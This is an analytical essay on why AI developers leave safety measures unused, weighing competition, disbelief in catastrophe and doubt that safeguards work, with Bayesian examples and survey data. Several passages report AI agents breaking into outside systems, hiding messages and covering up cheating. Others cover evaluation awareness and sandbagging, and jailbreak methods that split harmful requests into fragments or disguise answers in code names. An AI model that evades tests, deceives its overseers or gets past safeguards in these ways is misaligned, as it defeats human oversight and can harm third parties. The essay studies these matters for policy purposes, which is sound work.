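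A company that says it objects only to a bill's faults can be tested on that claim. It should say what it would accept, and then accept it when legislators offer it. Anthropic did roughly that over SB 1047. OpenAI preferred a federal law, which Congress showed little sign of passing, so its position left every developer without a binding rule in the meantime. A company that wanted no rule at all could have taken the same position, though that doesn't prove OpenAI acted in bad faith.

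SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a weaker test because it mostly holds companies to safety policies they write themselves. It can't force rivals to match one another, and Gallagher notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. A developer could support it for almost any reason. Anthropic endorsed it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, but doesn't say when that support began. That matters because a developer risks more by backing a bill that opponents can still defeat than by praising a law already in force. While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had signed comparable federal or European agreements.

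A developer's position on *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is more useful evidence of its real reason if we consider what would replace the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting them without any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. That would not help a developer worried about being undercut. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported pre-emption only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, which is what we would expect if its reason were competitive pressure.

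Political donations make a developer's real reason harder to judge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first funders of Leading the Future, a political committee set up in 2025 to oppose a patchwork of state AI laws. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so the donation is evidence about one powerful executive, but it is still hard to reconcile with the company's support for the act. Meta funded its own committees to back state candidates friendly to the industry, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI regulation. If competitive pressure were the real reason, we would expect donations in favour of regulation, and of these three donors only Anthropic gave that way.

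On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. It also endorsed four California bills, though it had lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what models can do. In the decision rule's terms, OpenAI was saying that its estimate of the danger had risen.

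The timing allows less flattering explanations. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* points out that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into outside systems and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Endorsing the state bills also required little sacrifice, since all four had already passed the legislature and Newsom signed two of them on the day of the announcement.

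OpenAI's call for federal rules is harder to dismiss. The Business Times also reports that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. Competitive pressure would lead a company to hide its own incidents while asking for a law that would make everyone report them, though this may look hypocritical, because the first company to disclose suffers alone. A company that only wanted credit for the proposal, and expected Congress to do nothing, would act the same way.

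NDTV reports that critics close to the White House have another explanation: the big companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. If so, support for a binding rule wouldn't show that a company wants to be safe. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which would cover only the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems and exempt startups. It would be better evidence if OpenAI used its money and goodwill to support a particular bill that had a chance of passing and would burden OpenAI itself.

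### Private papers and public words

Lawsuits and leaks sometimes let outsiders compare what a company said publicly with what its people wrote privately. Musk's suit against OpenAI revealed hundreds of pages of private emails, texts, meeting notes and diary entries (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Musk's complaint that the court never ruled on the merits, and the verdict does not settle any question about OpenAI's safety record.

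The earliest emails fit OpenAI's public story. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field) lists a June 2015 message in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. These messages were meant to be private, so they are good evidence that the concern was sincere at the time.

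The founders soon also worried about rivals. In December 2016 Musk wrote to associates at another of his companies that DeepMind was moving very fast, and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because it reduced the sense of urgency. By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google. But these emails are about money and legal structure, and they aren't evidence that competition led the founders to skip a safety measure.

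Testimony about OpenAI gives some evidence of why a developer left a safety measure unused. The company had a Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. TechCrunch reports that Rosie Campbell, a former member of one of OpenAI's disbanded safety teams, testified that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into use in India before the board had evaluated it. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Things* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said under oath that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the board.

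If both are right, OpenAI had the measure and didn't always apply it, but the reason is less clear. Campbell said that the GPT-4 version posed no great risk and that she worried about the precedent, so a sensible person could have skipped the review without denying that AI is dangerous. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports that Murati described her criticism as entirely about management, which fits weak organisation better than any doctrine. Campbell also conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that she thought its approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this speculative. That admission deserves more weight than her other remarks because it hurts the side she was helping.

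Court papers are biased because each side chooses them to win. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a memo about Altman because independent board members asked him to. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he included them to "paint a picture". The memo was private, but it was still a one-sided case against Altman.

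Short quotations also make a developer's reasons harder to judge. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* says that Brockman's diary called the nonprofit mission "a lie". In the longer version that TokenFeed quotes, Brockman didn't want to profess commitment to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing a b-corp it is a lie" (a B corporation is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). He was worried about making a false promise, not calling the mission itself a lie. TechCentral.ie reports Brockman's testimony that Musk, on leaving OpenAI in 2018, said he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety, and contrasted sheep who dictate safety with wolves who don't. That would be a plain statement of the argument from competition, but it rests on a defendant's memory of the man who was suing him.

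Meta's chatbot guidelines are better evidence about a particular measure. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. It allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children, though it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta replied that the passages were erroneous and contradicted its policies, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

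Outsiders can learn more from a rulebook than from an email, because people use the rulebook to build the product. The programmer Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best available on how these systems can be expected to behave. If Meta's explanation is right, the company was poorly organised and nobody noticed a bad rule. But its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had its chief ethicist. Either several departments missed the passages or some found them acceptable, and outsiders can't tell which from the rulebook alone.

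Later reports make it less likely that a simple mistake explains Meta's wider conduct. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in court. According to the documents, safety staff warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions, and Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors anyway. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls that some employees had "pushed hard" for. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports Meta's response that the state chose its documents selectively.

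If the filing is accurate, people at Meta saw the problem and proposed a known measure, but they lacked the authority to get it adopted. Disbelief in catastrophic risk can't explain the decision, since someone can want parental controls without believing in that risk. Cost, lost users and a dislike of restrictions all remain possible reasons.

### How far one observation should move a belief

An observer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much a single test should change their view. Suppose the observer thinks a developer lacks a classifier because of either competition, with a probability of 60%, or disbelief, with a probability of 40%. The developer's rivals then adopt classifiers, but the developer still doesn't.

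If competition were the cause, this would be surprising, so the observer gives it a likelihood of 0.2. (It isn't zero because the developer might be slow, or might doubt that its rivals' filters are real.) If disbelief were the cause, the observer would expect it and gives it a likelihood of 0.8. The new probability of competition is

(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 27%.

Competition was the most likely cause before the observation, and now has roughly one chance in four. The drop is large because the observation is four times as likely under the other cause, and the size of the change depends on that ratio. If the rivals' filters covered only some of their products, a developer under competitive pressure might well hold back, and the observer could raise the likelihood under competition to 0.5. The probability of competition would then fall only to 48%.

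By the same arithmetic, public statements are weak evidence of a developer's real reason. Suppose the developer announces that competition prevents it from acting. If that were true, it would say so with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If it actually disbelieved in the danger, it might find the excuse nearly as useful and give it with a probability of 0.8. The announcement therefore raises the probability that competition is the real reason only from 60% to 63%.

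### When several causes are each sufficient

The calculation assumed that exactly one cause was at work. Simple tests can mislead when a developer has two reasons for not adopting a measure and either would be enough on its own, such as competition and disbelief in the risk. If rivals adopt the measure and the developer still doesn't, an observer may wrongly conclude that competition wasn't a reason. If a frightening new study fails to move the developer while rivals are still holding out, another observer may wrongly rule out disbelief. In each case, the remaining reason was enough to prevent adoption.

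The answer changes if both causes could be present. Suppose the observer initially assigns a 40% probability to competition alone, 30% to disbelief alone and 30% to both. After rivals adopt the measure, the probability that the developer still doesn't adopt it is 0.2 if competition is the only cause and 0.8 in the other two cases, because disbelief alone is enough to stop it.

| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood | After |
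|---|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | 40% | 0.2 | 14% |
| Disbelief alone | 30% | 0.8 | 43% |
| Both, each sufficient | 30% | 0.8 | 43% |

The test has nearly ruled out competition as the only reason, but the probability that competition is a reason at all has fallen only from 70% to 57%. Repeating the test can't distinguish between the last two rows, because both predict the same behaviour.

Two kinds of observation can help show whether competition or doubt about the danger keeps a developer from using a safety measure. The first is what the developer does when both obstacles disappear, for instance when rivals have adopted the measure and the developer has publicly accepted the danger. If it then adopts the measure, at least one of the two was holding it back, and the order in which they disappeared may show which. The second is how the same developer treats different measures. Appointing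 a senior risk officer hardly slows a developer down and loses it almost no customers, so competition can hardly explain why it lacks one. If it appoints a risk officer but still runs no classifier, competition and direct cost become more plausible reasons for the missing classifier.

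## Disbelief in catastrophic risk

A developer that doesn't expect AI to cause a catastrophe (a low *p* in the decision rule) has a simple reason to skip a measure meant to prevent one. But executives who say they don't believe in catastrophe can mean several things, and in most cases they would still have good reasons to take precautions.

### Four kinds of disbelief

Part of the confusion is that people mean different things by "catastrophe". People in the field give estimates of *p(doom)*, the probability that AI leads to disaster, but Wikipedia's *P(doom)* notes that they don't all mean the same disaster. Some mean human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a much lower threshold, with outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Someone can therefore think extinction is absurd and still expect a chatbot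 to help a terrorist.

A developer may believe that catastrophe is impossible, which puts *p* at zero for every model, now and later. It may think catastrophe is possible but unlikely, which makes *p* small. It may think catastrophe is far off, with *p* close to zero today and higher in ten or twenty years. Or it may accept that AI could soon cause a catastrophe but deny that its own model could, perhaps because stronger models are already on the market.

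| Belief about catastrophe | Measures it would make pointless | Measures it leaves worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Tests for loss of control, and anything else useful only against catastrophe | Measures that also prevent ordinary harm, such as hacking filters and weight security |
| Improbable | Expensive measures useful only against catastrophe, if *p* is low enough | Cheap measures, and expensive ones if the possible loss is very large |
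| Distant | Safeguards against abilities that models don't have yet | Tests that would show the danger approaching, and defences that take years to build |
| Possible, but not from this model | Extra safeguards on this model | The tests that support the claim, a model card, and a safety framework for later models |

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) comes close to the belief that catastrophe is distant. It accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that other harms are more urgent given researchers' limited resources. A developer that agrees still needs dangerous-capability tests to find out if the danger is no longer distant. A developer that thinks only other companies' models are dangerous needs them too. It also can't dismiss the risk from its own model just because stronger ones exist, if those models refuse weapons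 requests and its own doesn't.

### Measures that also prevent ordinary harm

Developers who believe catastrophe is very unlikely can argue that a safety measure isn't worth adopting if it guards only against catastrophe.

Many known safety measures are useful even if catastrophic risk is not real. Securing a model's weights protects the developer's most expensive product from theft, whether or not anyone would ever build a weapon with it. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking applies to ordinary ransomware as well as to an attack on a power grid. Incident reporting is useful even after events that kill nobody. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the victim and other developers needed to know how it had happened.

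The premise fits two other measures better. Tests of whether a model would try to escape human control have little use except to guard against disaster. Classifiers for biological weapons also guard mainly against rare, very large harms. But the classifiers' value depends on whether a person would misuse the model, so a developer who rejects every AI takeover scenario could still want them.

Disbelief in catastrophic risk doesn't fully explain why Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them, which would explain why the company has no plan for controlling very capable systems. But a developer whose only reason was disbelief would drop the tests for loss of control and keep the measures against everyday harm, whereas the institute also gave Mistral an F for current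 harms and told it to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks.

In February 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called extreme risks from AI science fiction and a calculated diversion, according to Ta Nea's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026). He said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. In September he said companies should concentrate on systems to contain and monitor AI agents, as *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* reports. His statements imply that he considers several known safety measures worth having.

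### The sceptics' case

The second premise, that catastrophe is very unlikely, has serious defenders. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne break the case for existential risk into two claims, either of which a sceptic can reject to avoid the conclusion: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, doubts that today's methods will lead to AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports his remarks in Seoul in October 2026. LeCun said that current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. He expects progress to come gradually and in separate fields, which would rule out the sudden appearance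 of a superhuman system.

This is a reasonable argument against the risk of a takeover, but a much weaker one against the risk of misuse. Hacking is software work, which LeCun exempts, and a would-be poisoner needs established knowledge rather than original science. LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that AI is safer to develop than jet aircraft if there are proper safety standards. He is therefore assuming that developers use the kind of measures that some of them leave out.

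Other sceptics reject the second claim because they see no reason a powerful machine would want to harm anyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI isn't alive and has no goals of its own, so the fear that it will decide to kill people is a category error. LeCun argues similarly in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* that the drive to dominate comes from biology and doesn't follow from intelligence. Andreessen accepted that AI would make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but he wanted to address this with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI, not limits on the models.

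A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal applies the argument about motives to the Hugging Face attack. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticizing apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement. They see little evidence that the agents had a will of their own, even though the agents hid messages, broke rules and covered up cheating. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a badly secured test environment, and turned off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

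If that account is right, the attack is good evidence that safeguards and secure test environments are worth having, but poor evidence that machines have hostile intentions. The paper says that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models "subject to reasonable safeguards", so a developer that lacks such safeguards can't rely on that finding.

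Mensch has a different reason for thinking that powerful AI won't destroy humanity, which is that people can stop it. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports an interview in which he argued that "AI is still software" and runs on physical machines that operators can disconnect. He blamed the recent incidents on poor design and supervision. LeCun agrees, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling such incidents "totally preventable".

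An off switch helps only if the operator notices the problem and wants to stop it. This defence is particularly odd for Mistral, because the company can't shut down downloaded copies of its open-weight models, and a criminal running one would not want to.

The Breakthrough essay's most useful advice is to examine the path to each supposed disaster and to worry about catastrophe more than extinction. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tried to rule out ways AI could end humanity. The study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, though a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The essay concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) similarly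 dismisses extinction by 2030 but calls many other risks from AI real.

None of these sceptics therefore gives developers a good reason to skip misuse safeguards altogether, though they do give reasons to spend less on testing whether AI systems seek power.

### What AI researchers believe

The largest surveys on the question come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the project's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

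AI Impacts collected answers for the next round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean answer was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, about half the researchers answered below 10%.

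Critics say the questions push people towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took extinction as their starting point, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts partly addresses this by assigning different wordings at random, as its *FAQ* describes. In 2023 every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. But all the versions asked about the same kind of disaster, so randomizing the wording can't remove an effect they share.

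A researcher can also put the chance of extinction at 10% and rarely think about it. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, around 70% about dangerous groups using AI to obtain tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Researchers therefore worry more about the misuse that filters address than about the takeover that LeCun and Andreessen dispute.

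The belief that catastrophe is distant has become harder to defend. In 2016 the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 they had moved that date to 2042, though they gave a much later date, 2098, when asked about automating every occupation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in a smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, only 7.8% found it not at all plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

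For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had contacted. He found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool its makers can control and switch off, and the other that advanced systems will develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Yet 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of the sceptics don't think the subject is a waste of time.

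Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments. One of these is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. They may also have known the idea because they were already worried and sought out the literature. When Field gave respondents short texts to read, some of which argued that the danger is real, their opinions barely changed.

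These surveys describe AI researchers better than AI companies. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts sample probably under-represents staff at frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew names. Only about 18 of Field's respondents worked in industry.

### Small probabilities and very large losses

A safety measure may be worth its cost even if catastrophe is very unlikely, provided the loss would be large enough. If a measure would prevent half the loss, the break-even probability of catastrophe is the measure's cost divided by half the loss. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical measure that costs $25 million.

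| Whose loss counts | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company's, which can't exceed its value of $20 billion | $20 billion | 1 in 400 |
| Everyone's, in a financial disaster | $100 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Everyone's, if a million people die and each life counts as $10 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |

A company can believe expert warnings of catastrophe and still decline to use a safety measure, because it can't lose more than everything it has. Beyond that point, a larger catastrophe makes no difference to its own calculation. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of reaching catastrophic scale by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. Suppose a developer accepts 10% for one such risk and spreads it evenly over 100 comparable models. Its own model then has a 1 in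 1,000 chance of causing the disaster. That chance is too low to justify the measure if the company counts only its own losses, but high enough if it counts everyone's.

Sceptics reply that tiny probabilities of enormous losses shouldn't drive decisions. Philosophers illustrate the problem with *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill trillions of people by magic if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the number of victims is large enough, you should pay according to a simple expected-value calculation. The same reasoning can support opposite policies, since slowing AI down might have a tiny chance of preventing the discovery of a cure for a future plague.

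AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that nobody can estimate the probability properly. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. The published figures look unreliable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert estimates from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. It takes them from a website run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. The list puts Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, at about 50%, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he gave a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade.

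This is a strong objection to costly policies that rest only on a guess about extinction, but a much weaker one to misuse safeguards. A 1 in 2,000 chance is high enough to take seriously, since engineers routinely plan for less likely accidents. People have also made biological weapons and broken into computer systems before, so estimates of misuse can draw on some history. And if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, a developer can't claim to know that it is negligible.

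### Believing in the danger and leaving measures unused

If disbelief were the main reason developers leave safety measures unused, leaders who fear catastrophe would run the most careful companies. Anthropic fits this prediction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of disaster at 10–25%, and the company has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral also fits, since its leader is sceptical of catastrophic risk and the company has the lowest grade.

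Elon Musk does not dismiss catastrophic risk. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20%. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Musk answered that "Dario is right", as Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports. Yet Musk's company, xAI, got an F in the index and has no evident safety team.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. All three companies still leave known measures unused, as SaferAI's scores showed.

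These leaders may fear future systems and not the models they sell today, which might justify a thin filter on a weak model. But a leader who expects a dangerous system in a few years should want a senior risk officer and an internal audit in place before it arrives, so fear of future systems can't justify going without them. The leaders' public estimates may also be insincere. But if Musk means what he says, disbelief can't be the reason that xAI lacks a safety team.

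Developers don't always need to believe in catastrophic risk to adopt safety measures. Meta released its Llama Guard filter and published a safety framework while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought the danger imaginary. LeCun didn't run the company, though, so this doesn't show what Mark Zuckerberg believed. Chinese developers follow many safety rules because the law requires it, whatever their managers think. Belief probably matters most for measures that have no everyday use and aren't legally required, such as tests for loss of control. For those, somebody with influence over the company has to take the danger seriously.

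### Whether disbelief follows from interest

Disbelief could also result from not wanting to adopt a measure. A developer that would lose money by taking precautions has a motive to conclude that they are unnecessary. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch told CNBC Mistral would not slow down. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* points out that a company trying to catch up loses more from a slowdown than one in front.

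Sceptics also accuse those who warn of catastrophe of self-interest. Mensch says that large companies may gain from stressing risks if that reduces competition, and TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* quotes LeCun's advice not to listen to chief executives, who have an interest in making their products sound powerful. LeCun has an interest too, since his company, AMI Labs, is pursuing an alternative to the language models he criticizes. Field's survey is consistent with either side's accusation. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Industry staff may have talked themselves out of believing in the danger, but safety researchers' careers depend on it. People also probably chose their jobs partly because of what they already believed.

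Timing is better evidence of whether business interests caused these beliefs. LeCun put his p(doom) below 1% in 2023, well before he founded AMI Labs, so his current business can't have caused that belief. However, he was then working for Meta, which had its own reasons to welcome it. Mensch made his remarks in 2026, three years after co-founding Mistral, so they can't show whether his belief or his business interest came first.

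In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and that July he launched xAI to build one. If self-interest shaped belief, his estimate of the danger should have fallen once he had a company to protect, but he kept giving high odds of catastrophe in public. xAI still left known safety measures unused.

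## Doubt that the measures work

A developer can worry about what its model might do and still leave out a safeguard because it expects the safeguard to prevent little of the harm. In the decision rule, this developer assigns a low *e*, the share of the harm that a measure would prevent, while a developer that doesn't believe in the danger assigns a low *p*.

A developer needs strong doubts about a measure to justify going without it. In the invented example, once rivals had adopted the measure too, it cost $5 million and was worth $20 million multiplied by *e*, the share of the harm it prevents. The developer should therefore decline only if it expects the measure to prevent less than a quarter of the harm, or less than a twentieth if it counts everyone's losses and not just its own. Showing that somebody can break a safeguard isn't enough to lower the estimate of *e* to those levels.

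A developer that sincerely believes the danger is real but the filters are useless should ask whether to release the model at all. Doubt about filters therefore rarely explains releasing a model without them, unless the developer also thinks that the danger is imaginary or small, or that the benefits of release are very large.

Developers can doubt the effectiveness of safeguards that attackers break, tests that mislead, and protections that users remove from a downloaded model. None of these doubts could explain the wide gap that SaferAI found in governance.

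### Safeguards that attackers can break

In 2025, researchers broke many published defences, often by adapting their attacks to each one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found weaknesses in every system it has examined.

Anthropic's classifiers failed in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier version that screened requests and answers separately. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a harmless document and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model answer in riddles or code names, so that the answer looked harmless when screened without the request.

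A developer that says no safeguard is unbreakable is therefore right, but some safeguards are much harder to break than others. The AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, two of the four models withstood every attack.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of that result. FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 common techniques and left out methods that adjust to a target's responses. Those methods are more powerful but also more complex and expensive. A model that passes can resist cheap, widely available attacks but may still be vulnerable to a determined expert.

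Anthropic's replacement classifier reads each answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. Before the change, testers took an average of 27 hours to find an attack that worked on all eight test questions. Afterwards they found only one, which took 100 hours. In more than 1,700 hours of testing a later version, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the company's bounty programme did break an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. These are Anthropic's own figures, but FAR.AI's outside test is consistent with them.

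Even a safeguard that eventually fails can prevent harm, because many attackers lack the time or skill to get through. In a public attack contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants managed even one successful attack. Attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% when they disguised the questions and answers with one jailbreak method, and to 49% with another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way gets less competent help, although other attacks may reduce the model's accuracy less.

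Developers can also combine several imperfect barriers. Suppose a company uses refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each stops 80% of harmful attempts. If the barriers fail independently, 0.8% of attempts get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all fail on the same attempts, 20% get through, the same as with one barrier.

| How the three layers fail | Attempts that get through | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
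|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 8% |
| 5% of attempts beat every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest | 5.4% | 42% |
| Always on the same attempts | 20% | 89% |

In the middle row, the shared weakness accounts for nearly all the attacks that get through. The company would gain little by improving one filter and much more by adding a barrier that fails on different attacks. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend screening a model's requests, reasoning and answers, and monitoring its internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes of internal activity seem to pick up different signs of danger than a separate classifier does, and that the two work better together.

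The last column shows why persistence matters. An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then reuse or share it. A low success rate per attempt protects much better if the developer also closes the accounts of people who keep trying and fixes weaknesses when it discovers them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can do both, so it has little reason to think safeguards are useless.

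### Tests that may not measure the danger

A developer might also skip dangerous-capability or behaviour tests because it doesn't trust the results. Much of the evidence for this doubt comes from companies that run the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says models are getting better at spotting fake data and obstacles that look planted. Newer models may therefore detect that a test is artificial when earlier models did not.

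AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Business Standard, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model that recognises a test could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, to hide a dangerous ability. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was in a test.

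In a study that two OpenAI researchers published in November 2026, all six models tested respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real programming work. This is the opposite of the fear that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

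A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers had only six models and could match test cases to real ones only roughly. But models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a developer could still use the test to compare models, though not to predict how often one would misbehave.

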